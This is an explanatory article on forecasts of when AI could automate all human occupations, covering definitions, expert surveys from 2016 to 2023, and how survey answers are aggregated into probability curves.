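# Forecasts of when AI will have automated all human occupations

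## What a forecast of full automation predicts

Full automation of labor is the point when, for every human occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, economists and practiced forecasters have tried to predict when that will happen. Their dates come from surveys, forecasting platforms and mathematical models of the economy, and range from the 2030s to well into the next century, though some respondents answer "never".

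Some of that spread is disagreement about technology. Some of it arises because the forecasters answered different questions, and public discussion often runs four events together:

- Machines can do every task that people do for pay.
- Machines can do every occupation as a whole.
- Machines can do all non-physical work, roughly the work that a person could do from a computer.
- People no longer have paid work.

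Unlike the end of paid work, which is a change in the labor market, the other three events concern what machines can do. All three could happen while most adults still had jobs.

### Tasks and occupations

A task is a single piece of work, such as drafting a contract or changing a dressing. A job is the set of tasks one person does, and an occupation is a group of jobs with very similar main tasks. For example, AI systems might do half of a lawyer's usual tasks without replacing the lawyer (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019, *Forecasting Transformative AI*).

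The most important definitions for this subject come from a series of surveys of AI researchers. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, asking some about tasks and others about occupations. They defined high-level machine intelligence as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They defined full automation of labor as occurring "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

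The wording is demanding. "Unaided" excludes a machine that needs a person to correct its work. "Every task" includes physical tasks, so a system that writes excellent software but cannot wire a house does not qualify. "More cheaply" excludes a robot surgeon that matches the best human surgeon at ten times the cost. The cost condition reflects how firms choose between labor and machines. In the standard economic account, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarizes, a firm gives each task to whichever costs less. The date therefore depends on wages as well as engineering. If workers who lose their jobs to machines accept lower pay, machines have to become cheaper still to meet the definition.

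Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also told respondents to ignore aspects of work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. Courts want human jurors, however well a machine might weigh the evidence, and without this exclusion one such role could postpone full automation forever. A patient may also want a human nurse for company, and an audience may want a human violinist, but respondents had to decide for themselves whether the exclusion covered such preferences.

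If an occupation consists only of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reported the first survey in the series, calls the questions of when machines could do all tasks and when they could do all occupations "logically similar". Respondents have nevertheless answered them differently. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116.

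Economic research on how firms design jobs gives one reason to distinguish conceptually between automating all tasks and automating all occupations. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models production as a sequence of steps that a firm groups into jobs. Broader jobs require more skills of each worker but less coordination between workers. When AI takes over a chain of consecutive steps, the worker needs only the skill to check the final output. The occupation then still has a person in it, even though AI does most of the steps. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), AI can take one task out of a weakly linked bundle and leave a narrower human job, while strong links between tasks can keep the whole bundle intact. Checking and coordinating are also tasks. A forecaster who counts them should give both events the same date, but one who thinks of tasks as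 a list of separate activities may leave them out.

Other surveys use different thresholds. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues deliberately made their definition stricter than an earlier one, which required a machine to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked their main sample about machines that collectively outperform "the median human paid to do that task" on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, with no condition on cost. Such differences can change the forecast date by decades. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same conference attendees when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people were then paid to do. The median answers for an even chance were 10, 25 and 50 years, respectively.

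A forecast about non-physical work has to define which work counts as non-physical. Many forecasts use the label artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose definition varies between forecasts and may or may not include physical work. O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, gives some idea of the boundary. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) describes a screening of O\*NET's 18,786 tasks in which the language model GPT-4 judged where language models could save at least 10% of a worker's time. It selected 11,768 tasks, or 62.6%. Even this low threshold excluded more than a third of the tasks, including the predominantly physical ones. Saving 10% of a worker's time is far from automation, so the 62.6% measures how much work language models could help with.

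### Feasibility and adoption

Automation is feasible when machines could do the work, and adopted when employers use them for it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told survey respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, they defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. By that definition, a task can be feasible before anyone has built a machine to do it. Adoption may then take years, while factories produce the machines, legislators change licensing rules and customers get used to the idea.

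For this reason, a forecast of employment cannot be used as a forecast of capability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compares the expectations of five groups: academic economists, people who work at AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a strong record of accuracy, and members of the public. In all five, the median forecast is that AI will advance a great deal by 2030 while labor force participation falls only slightly, by about as much as demographic change would explain.

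The labor force participation rate is the share of adults who work or are looking for work, so it is an imperfect measure of the end of paid work. It includes people who lose their jobs to machines and keep applying for others, and it excludes people who retire, even from jobs no machine could have done.

### Why "all" is a moving target

Automation changes the work people do for a living. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) distinguish two effects. Displacement occurs when machines take over workers' tasks, which reduces the need for labor in existing work. Reinstatement occurs when new tasks arise in which people have an advantage, which brings labor back into production. Long-run employment depends on the balance between the two. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that displacement was faster, especially in manufacturing, and reinstatement weaker in the three decades before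 their paper than in earlier years.

A large amount of new work appears over a lifetime. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by Autor and colleagues that about six in ten American workers in 2018 had a job title that was not yet in use in 1940. For professionals the figure was 74%. The pace from decade to decade is harder to establish because estimates show opposite trends. In the data of Autor and colleagues, titles added in the previous decade accounted for 3.8% of labor input in 1990 and 11.4% in 2000. An older study by Lin, which used different catalogs of job titles, found that the share of employment in new work fell from 8.2% in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000.

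Someone forecasting in 1940 when machines would be able to do "all occupations" would have had to choose between the occupations of 1940 and those that existed when the forecast came true. Modern surveys involve the same choice but treat it in different ways. Gruetzemacher and colleagues fixed the list by asking about tasks that people are "currently paid to do". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues first asked respondents to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, but then defined full automation in terms of "any occupation", without specifying whether this meant present or future occupations.

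Even a fixed list can miss work that people already do. Prompt engineers, who write and refine instructions for AI models, are one example. *Noise is Signal* (2026), a study of job advertisements, reports that a search of O\*NET for "prompt engineer" in June 2026 returned 20 results, including aerospace engineers and civil engineers, but none that described the role. Forecasting is harder with a running list, because the answer depends on whether people come up with new work faster than machines learn to do it. Some economists have modeled this formally.

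### How to read a probability curve

Most careful forecasts give a cumulative probability curve rather than a single year. For each future year, the curve shows the chance that AI will have automated all human occupations by then, so it can only rise or stay level. Forecasters usually summarize it with the years in which it reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the combined forecast for AI systems that can collectively do 99% of paid human tasks reached 10% after about 22 years, 50% after about 50 and 90% after about 97. Counting from 2018, those dates are 2040, 2068 and 2115. The chance that the event falls between two dates is the difference between their probabilities, so this forecast gives a 40% chance that it happens between 2040 and 2068 and another 40% chance that it happens between 2068 and 2115. Quoting only 2068 omits most of the forecast,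 because 2068 is just the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The 75 years between the 10% and 90% dates show how unsure the group was.

Surveys obtain the points in two ways. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents say in how many years the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Under the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that the event will have happened within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. The two should trace the same curve, though in practice the fixed-years framing produces later dates. AI Impacts, the research project behind the series of researcher surveys, explains in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) how it combines the answers. It fits a smooth curve from a standard family, the gamma distributions, to each respondent's three points, and then averages the curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that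 the event has happened by year *t*, the aggregate forecast for *n* respondents is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*.

Averaging probabilities in this way is different from averaging dates. Suppose half of a group is sure the event will come around 2040 and the other half is sure it will come around 2140. The average probability rises to 50% near 2040, stays almost flat for a century, and then rises to 100%. If even a few people change their minds, the group's 50% date can jump by decades.

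Answers of "never" need special treatment because a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, which keeps the respondent's curve near zero for any period of interest. If a tenth of respondents give only such answers, the aggregate cannot pass 90% in that period, and the others must average about 56% for it to reach 50%. Zhang and colleagues, who combined their curves by a different method, warn that the approach to 100% distorts the far end of their forecast, so dates for 10% and 50% are safer to compare than dates for 90%.

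### An economy with ten occupations

A hypothetical economy of 1,000 workers in ten occupations shows how far apart the four events can occur. Bookkeepers, translators, programmers and insurance clerks work entirely at computers, while drivers, cooks, electricians, farmhands, surgeons and nurses also work with their hands.

| Year | Event | Occupations that machines can do | People in paid work |
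|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | Machines can do all non-physical work | 4 of 10 | 960 |
| 2045 | Machines can do every task | 9 of 10 | 800 |
| 2053 | Machines can do every occupation | 10 of 10 | 650 |
| 2090 | Nobody has paid work | 10 of 10 | 0 |

By 2034 machines can do everything the four desk occupations involve, along with the nurses' record-keeping and the electricians' invoices. The last task they master is turning a frail patient in bed, in 2045. For each of a nurse's tasks, there is then a machine that does it better and more cheaply than a nurse. But a ward would need five different machines, and passing patients between them costs more than a nurse's wage. A single machine cannot work a whole shift for less than a nurse until 2053. (If passing patients between machines counts as a task, then machines cannot do every task until 2053.) Hospitals keep hiring nurses for decades afterwards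 because patients ask for them and the law requires a human signature on each chart.

Suppose an eleventh occupation appears in 2050, when some former bookkeepers start to earn a living by settling disputes between owners of machines, and machines cannot do that work until 2061. Full automation still comes in 2053 if a forecaster counts only the original ten occupations, but not until 2061 if the forecaster counts whatever work people do at the time.

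Forecasters who all foresaw the course of automation perfectly could still publish 2034, 2045, 2053, 2061 or 2090 as the year in which machines take over human work, depending on which event they were dating. Two forecasters who both say 2045 disagree if one means non-physical work and the other means every task. So when two published dates differ, or one group's date moves between surveys, it is important to find out whether the forecasters expect different things of machines or were answering questions about different events.

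## The first forecasts and surveys, up to 2019

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Later writers often date the line to 1965, the year of his book *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965). *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960 and quotes the surrounding passage, which makes the prediction less simple than the line alone suggests.

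Simon was forecasting which occupations people would have in 1980. He expected firms to divide work by comparative advantage, with machines taking the tasks where their lead over people was largest, even if they were better at everything. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes an example from an essay Simon published the same year. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms would employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in work in rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some services that depend on face-to-face contact.

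For this reason Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had anything like high-level machine intelligence in mind. But Simon also wrote in the essay that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of replacing "any and all human functions in organizations". The two statements are compatible, because a firm may still give a job to a person when the machine that could do it is more profitable elsewhere. Simon was predicting only what machines could do, whereas modern surveys also require that the machines be cheaper. He was wrong even about capability. He expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade and thought matching the eyes, hands and legs would take longer. Forty-two years later, Langlois still considered machines far from matching human perception and movement.

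Like Simon, the mathematician I. J. Good was optimistic. He guessed in 1962 that machines would be working on the hardest problems of science by 1978, and in 1970 he estimated that an "ultraintelligent machine" would arrive in 1994, give or take ten years. But Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Most early AI researchers published no date, and Muehlhauser suggests that the doubters may have had less reason to write one down, so famous predictions are poor evidence of what the field as a whole believed.

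Surveys partly avoid this problem because everyone in a defined group answers the same question. The earliest survey Muehlhauser found is from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. He knows of no other expert survey on the subject between then and 2005.

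### Surveys about "most human professions"

Participants in the surveys from 2012 to 2019 answered before ChatGPT existed, so the dates they gave are no guide to what researchers expect now. The surveys still matter because later rounds reused their questions and methods of calculation, and because they provide a baseline for judging how far opinion has moved.

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when machines would match a typical person in "most human professions". They called this high-level machine intelligence, a much lower threshold than doing "every task better and more cheaply". They received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Müller and Bostrom had approached the 100 most cited AI authors, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and people who had attended conferences on the philosophy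 of AI and on artificial general intelligence (the attempt to build machines with general rather than specialized abilities).

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, criticizes this sample because only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the most cited authors, while 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, where 64% of delegates replied. People who choose to work on general intelligence may well expect it sooner than other researchers do, and the conference group did give earlier dates than the other respondents.

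Walsh therefore put the same question to a broader range of researchers in January and February 2017. He received answers from 200 authors at two general AI conferences and from 101 robotics experts, who were either authors at a leading robotics conference or fellows of a professional society. For comparison, he surveyed 548 readers of The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics. The table gives the median date for each probability.

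| Respondents | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's sample, 2012–13 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AI experts, 2017 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts, 2017 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation, 2017 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The experts' 50% dates were more than two decades later than the readers'. The readers were not representative of the public, because they were mostly well educated and had reached the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten top human poker players, which may have made rapid progress seem more likely. The experts' 90% dates, 2109 and 2118, depend on how Walsh's interpolation treated open-ended answers, because the list of dates respondents chose from ended with 2100, "after 2100" and "never".

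Before giving a date, Walsh's respondents judged which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. Frey and Osborne had used the same 70 to train the model behind their estimate that 47% of US employment was at risk. The robotics experts picked 29.0 occupations on average, the AI experts 31.1 and the readers 36.5. People who picked more occupations also tended to give earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence.

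Some experts answer "never" when asked for a date. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when "superintelligence" would arrive, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Walsh reports that of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". The options were too broad to yield a 50% date.

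### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

The first survey in this group to ask about full automation of labor took place in May and June 2016. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The survey took about 12 minutes and offered payment. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views about the future of AI.

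Four in five researchers did not answer, so the respondents could still have been unusual. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on respondents and non-respondents and found that respondents had spent fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,700 against 4,500). Neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence, so these differences probably had little effect on the forecast dates. This comparison would miss differences in opinion unrelated to a person's career.

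Most participants were asked about all tasks, and a smaller group was asked about all occupations. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the second group answered more questions before being asked about full automation of labor. They first estimated when four present-day occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen.

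Each question had two forms, one with fixed probabilities and one with fixed years. The fixed years were 10, 20 and 50, but a typing error changed 50 to 40 in the question about all tasks.

The aggregate forecast put the chance of automating all occupations at 10% within 20 years and 50% within 122 years. For all tasks, the chance was 10% within 9 years and 50% within 45 years. Counting from 2016, the 50% dates are 2138 for all occupations and 2061 for all tasks.

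A prediction-market question, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, gives the first of those dates as 2138, but the 2025 journal article by Grace and colleagues on the later rounds gives it as 2136. Rounding probably explains the difference, because the 2018 journal version of the original paper has 122 years in the text and 120 in the abstract, counted from 2016. The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the forecast.

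Answers varied greatly with where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor within 104 years, compared with 131 years for those who had studied in Europe and 169 for North America. Most researchers seem not to have known how much they disagreed. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace notes that more than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when machines could do all tasks.

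AI Impacts also published the plain median answers, before any curve-fitting:

| Event | Years until 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 / 10 / 20 | 50% / 75% / 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 / 13.5 / 20 | 30% / 60% / 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 / 30 / 50 | 5% / 20% / 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 / 50 / 100 | 0% / 1% / 10% |
| An occupation among the last to be automatable | 50 / 100 / 200 | 0% / 0% / 3.5% |
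| All occupations | 50 / 90 / 200 | 0% / 0.01% / 3% |
| All tasks | 15 / 40 / 100 | 1% / 10% / 30% (within 40 years) |

The form of the question made a large difference. Among respondents who gave years, the median time until a 50% chance of automating surgeons' work was 30 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 50 years was only 50%. For all occupations, the median chance within 20 years was 0.01%, a thousandth of the figure for all tasks.

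The medians are also slightly inconsistent. The median for a 50% chance of being automatable is 90 years for all occupations but 100 years for one of the last, even though the full set cannot become automatable before that one does. Respondents evidently did not have a precise timetable for the next century in mind, so small differences between such dates should carry no weight.

The paper's summary table gives slightly different medians of 50, 100 and 200 years for full automation of labor. With those figures the inconsistency disappears, but the aggregate forecast of 122 years is later than either version of the median. The way Grace and colleagues combined the answers helps explain why.

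### From three answers to one curve

The later AI Impacts surveys reused the 2016 method of fitting a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers, averaging the curves, and reading the 10% and 50% dates off the average. The method works for both forms of the question because each answer pairs a number of years with a probability.

A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. Its density at *t* years from now is

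*f*(*t*) = *t*ᵏ⁻¹ exp(−*t*/*θ*) / [Γ(*k*) *θ*ᵏ],

where Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The chance *F*(*t*) that the event has happened by year *t* is the area under this density from 0 to *t*. If the respondent's pairs are (*t*₁, *p*₁), (*t*₂, *p*₂) and (*t*₃, *p*₃), a least-squares fit chooses the *k* and *θ* that make

[*F*(*t*₁) − *p*₁]² + [*F*(*t*₂) − *p*₂]² + [*F*(*t*₃) − *p*₃]²

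as small as possible. Two numbers cannot usually match three pairs exactly, so the curve may miss some of the answers slightly.

The fit matters most when the answers stop long before the date being estimated. Suppose a respondent gave the median fixed-years answers for all occupations: 0% within 10 years, 0.01% within 20 and 3% within 50. The fitted curve would reach 50% after about 105 years. Changing the 20-year answer to 0.1% would delay that to about 150 years, because a higher early chance with the same 3% at year 50 implies a flatter curve. The respondent gave no answer for any year after the 50th, so the 50% date comes from the assumption that the curve belongs to the gamma family. The 122-year figure rests partly on extrapolations of this kind.

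Averaging the curves is a separate choice, and it gives a different result from asking what the median respondent thinks. Suppose Ana expects a 10% chance after 3 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 66, while Ben's answers are 30, 200 and 660 years. Gamma curves with *k* = 1 fit both almost exactly. For this shape, the chance that the event has not yet happened halves every 20 years for Ana and every 200 years for Ben, so the average curve is

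*F*(*t*) = 1 − ½ [2^(−*t*/20) + 2^(−*t*/200)].

The average curve reaches 50% after 52 years, when Ana's curve is at about 84% and Ben's is at 16%. The median of their 50% dates, which for two people is the midpoint, is 110 years. The average curve reaches 50% earlier because Ana's high probability at year 52 offsets Ben's low one.

The difference can also go the other way. If a third person gives the same answers as Ana, the median respondent's date becomes 20 years, but the average curve does not reach 50% until year 34. How late Ben's answers are affects the average curve but not the median. Something similar happened in 2016, although another reason the 122-year figure exceeds the median answer is that the average includes the fixed-years respondents, who gave later forecasts.

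Grace and colleagues estimated the precision of the average curve by bootstrapping, which meant redrawing the set of respondents at random 10,000 times and recalculating the curve each time. The 95% interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers, not how much researchers disagree. A very large survey could have a narrow interval even if hardly any respondent's forecast were close to the average.

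Walsh's survey provides weaker support for Grace and colleagues' result for all tasks than it appears to. They compared his experts' dates of 2061 and 2065 with 2057 from their own survey, called the two questions almost identical, and took the agreement as a sign that their result was robust. But Walsh had asked about most professions at the level of a typical human, a definition that Grace and colleagues describe elsewhere in their paper as less demanding than theirs. Their 2057 is also the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question alone. Walsh did not ask about all occupations, so the agreement has no bearing on the date for those.

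### Forecasts for paid tasks in 2018 and 2019

Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached people in person at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and collected email addresses from 406 of them, of whom 164 completed the survey. Their median estimate was that AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks that people were paid to do, and that this would rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

The survey separated its longer-term forecasts into those for many specialized systems that together cover the tasks and those for one broadly capable system that does so by itself. The medians mentioned earlier, 25 years for 90% of paid tasks and 50 years for 99%, are for specialized systems. For a single system, the median was 32.5 years for 90% of tasks and also 50 years for 99%.

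According to these answers, going from 90% to 99% of tasks takes as long as reaching 90%. The date for 99%, 2068, is still 70 years earlier than the 2016 survey's date for all occupations. The easier target could explain much of that gap, since the systems only had to match a typical human, at any cost, and could leave 1% of tasks undone.

The method of combining answers also produced earlier dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted gamma curves as in 2016, but took the median of the curves instead of the mean. In the example of Ana, her double and Ben, the median gives 20 years and the mean gives 34. In the real data for 99% of tasks, the median of the individual 50% dates was 50 years and their mean was 78. The researchers also treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the calculation. Fifteen of the 164 respondents gave such an answer for 99% of tasks, so the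 published date is based only on those who thought the event would happen at all.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers who had presented at ICML or NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and compared their forecasts with the 2016 results. The survey's main question asked about 90% of economically relevant tasks and had no cost condition, so the answers cannot be used to update the 2016 forecast of 122 years. In 2022, AI Impacts repeated the original question about all occupations.

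## Surveys of AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. AI Impacts had surveyed AI researchers a few months earlier, and it repeated the survey with nearly identical questions in autumn 2023. The two surveys give a rough measure of when researchers expected machines to be able to do all human work, before and after the release.

The first survey ran from June 12 to August 3, 2022. Grace and colleagues wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences they had used in 2016, and 738 people (17%) responded. The second survey ran from October 5 to 24, 2023. They added three conferences and a journal and wrote to every author they could reach from the six venues, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. In a trial on a tenth of the addresses, they had offered $50 to half the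 group. That half responded much more often, so they extended the offer to everyone.

Each respondent saw only some of the questions. The 2023 forecast for all tasks comes from 1,714 people, and the forecast for all occupations comes from 774. In both rounds, Grace and colleagues combined the answers using the same method as in 2016.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
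| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| People answering on tasks / occupations | 259 / 97 | 461 / 202 | 1,714 / 774 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of all occupations being automated moved 48 years earlier, and the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for all occupations had moved 26 years later, and the date for all tasks had moved by one year. The date for all occupations was 122 years away in the 2016 survey, 142 years in 2022 and 93 years in 2023.

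Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to check whether the change from 2022 to 2023 could be due to chance variation in who responded. The test compares averages after dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers, which limits the effect of extreme answers such as "10,000 years". Among respondents who gave a number of years for each probability, the average wait for a 50% chance had fallen by 12.5 years for all tasks (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4, *p* = .0001) and by 37.5 years for all occupations (13.1 to 62.0, *p* = .0052). If opinion had not changed, a difference as large as the second would turn up in about one in 200 surveys. The direction of the change is therefore fairly certain, but the wide interval for occupations leaves its size uncertain. About one year of each difference reflects the time that had passed between the surveys.

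The form of the question still made a large difference in 2023. For all tasks, respondents who gave years put the 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Both figures are below the 37 years that the two groups combined gave in 2022, so the forecasts moved earlier whichever form is used.

Grace and colleagues also made an indirect estimate. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, then assumed progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for all tasks than to the 93 they gave for all occupations. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because respondents' areas, such as speech recognition, do not cover all human work.

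### Four occupations and the last ones left

As in 2016, people who were asked about all occupations first estimated when four particular ones would be automated. Grace and colleagues published these estimates only as points on a chart, without numbers, but the chart also includes milestones whose dates they give. Truck driving falls between two tasks that they put 12 years after the 2023 survey, or about 2035, and retail sales comes slightly earlier. Surgery comes later than solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which respondents expected around 2050, and AI research comes later still.

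The same test as before measures how much the waits changed among respondents who gave years. A positive number means the wait was shorter in 2023.

| | Fall in the wait since 2022, in years | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 | .908 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 | .006 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 | .041 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 | .007 |
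| An occupation among the last to be automatable | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 | .026 |
| All occupations | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 | .005 |

The combined forecasts, which include the people who gave probabilities, moved earlier for all four occupations between 2022 and 2023. But in both years, researchers expected truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons to be automated later than researchers had expected in 2016. Only the forecast for AI researchers was earlier than in 2016.

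Grace and colleagues used O\*NET's occupational groups to sort the 2023 answers about which occupations would be the last to become automatable. The most common group was "Computer and Mathematical" with 91 answers, followed by the physical, life and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technical staff (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Apart from healthcare, these are largely desk, laboratory or studio jobs, and none of the manual trades made the top five. Many respondents may have named work close to their own, since the first group includes software developers, mathematicians and computer scientists, and the survey had just mentioned the occupation of AI researcher.

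### The spread behind the 2116 date

The 774 respondents disagreed widely, which a single date does not show. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the 2023 answers on all occupations without any curve-fitting. In the table, 15% of respondents gave a figure at or below the one in the second column, and 15% gave a figure at or above the one in the last column.

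| Question about all occupations | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 35 | 100 | 500 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Chance within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

Among respondents who gave years, the middle 70% put a 50% chance of full automation anywhere from 2043 to 2223. In 2016, the median forecasts had pointed to later automation, with a 90-year wait for a 50% chance and a 3% chance within 50 years.

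Few people ruled the event out altogether. The average answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, but this is because Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. An average that high implies that a little under 1% of these respondents answered "never" or something equivalent. The share was 25% in Etzioni's 2016 survey about superintelligence, but that survey listed "never" as one of four options, while these respondents had to think of writing it in. Those who received the other form of the question could express the same view only by giving very low probabilities. At least 15% of them gave no chance at all within 50 years.

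Adamczewski then looked at how the fitted curves were distributed in particular years. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents' curves are close to zero and a minority are high. For 2080 and 2100, they cluster near 0% and near 100%, with fewer in between. An average chance of 50% in the early 22nd century therefore mostly combines the views of people who think machines will almost certainly be able to do every occupation by then and people who think they almost certainly won't. Curves for the question about all tasks were less sharply divided.

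This division also affects the shape of the average curve. In Adamczewski's recalculation with the original method, the curve for all occupations reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (slightly earlier than the published 2116) and 80% in 2843. The curve for all tasks reaches those levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110.

### Why a distant date can jump by decades

The date for all occupations moved 48 years between the two rounds, but the 50% dates for specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in both rounds, including folding laundry, transcribing speech in a noisy room and writing a bestselling novel. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

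Much of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose that the chance of an event is the same every year, and call the chance that it happens within 50 years *p*. The chance that it has not happened after 50 years is 1 − *p*, and this shrinks by the same proportion each year, so the time *T* until it falls to one half is

*T* = 50 × log(0.5) / log(1 − *p*).

Raising *p*, the probability of full automation within the next 50 years, from 20% to 30% moves the 50% date from about 155 years away to about 97 years away.

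| Chance within 50 years | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 329 |
| 20% | 155 |
| 30% | 97 |
| 40% | 68 |
| 50% | 50 |

A small change of opinion moves a distant date more than a near one. In this simplified case, raising the chance of full automation within 50 years from 10% to 20% shortens the wait by 174 years, while raising it from 40% to 50% shortens it by only 18. The waits of 142 and 93 years from the 2022 and 2023 surveys correspond to chances of about 22% and 31% within 50 years, so by this measure the change of opinion was moderate.

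The forecast date of a near milestone cannot move much earlier. In 2023 researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks on the list at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and a forecast of 2030 cannot move 48 years earlier. If the chance of a milestone within ten years rises from 50% to 60%, again with a constant yearly chance, its 50% date moves from 10 years away to 7.6. This is a shift of about two and a half years, compared with 58 years for the distant milestone after the same ten-point rise.

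Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier, while the date for a typical task moved one year earlier. These results look less contradictory when each change is measured as a proportion of the wait. The wait for all occupations shrank by about 35%, from 142 years to 93. If the expected date for a task moved from 2032 to 2031, the wait shrank by 20%, from ten years in 2022 to eight in 2023. By this measure, researchers revised their forecast for all occupations more than their forecast for a typical task, but by less than a factor of two.

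The real average curve is in one respect more sensitive than the simplified one, because opinion is so divided. It rises by only 30 percentage points between 2110 and 2843. That averages one point every 24 years, though the rise is faster at the start of the period than at the end.

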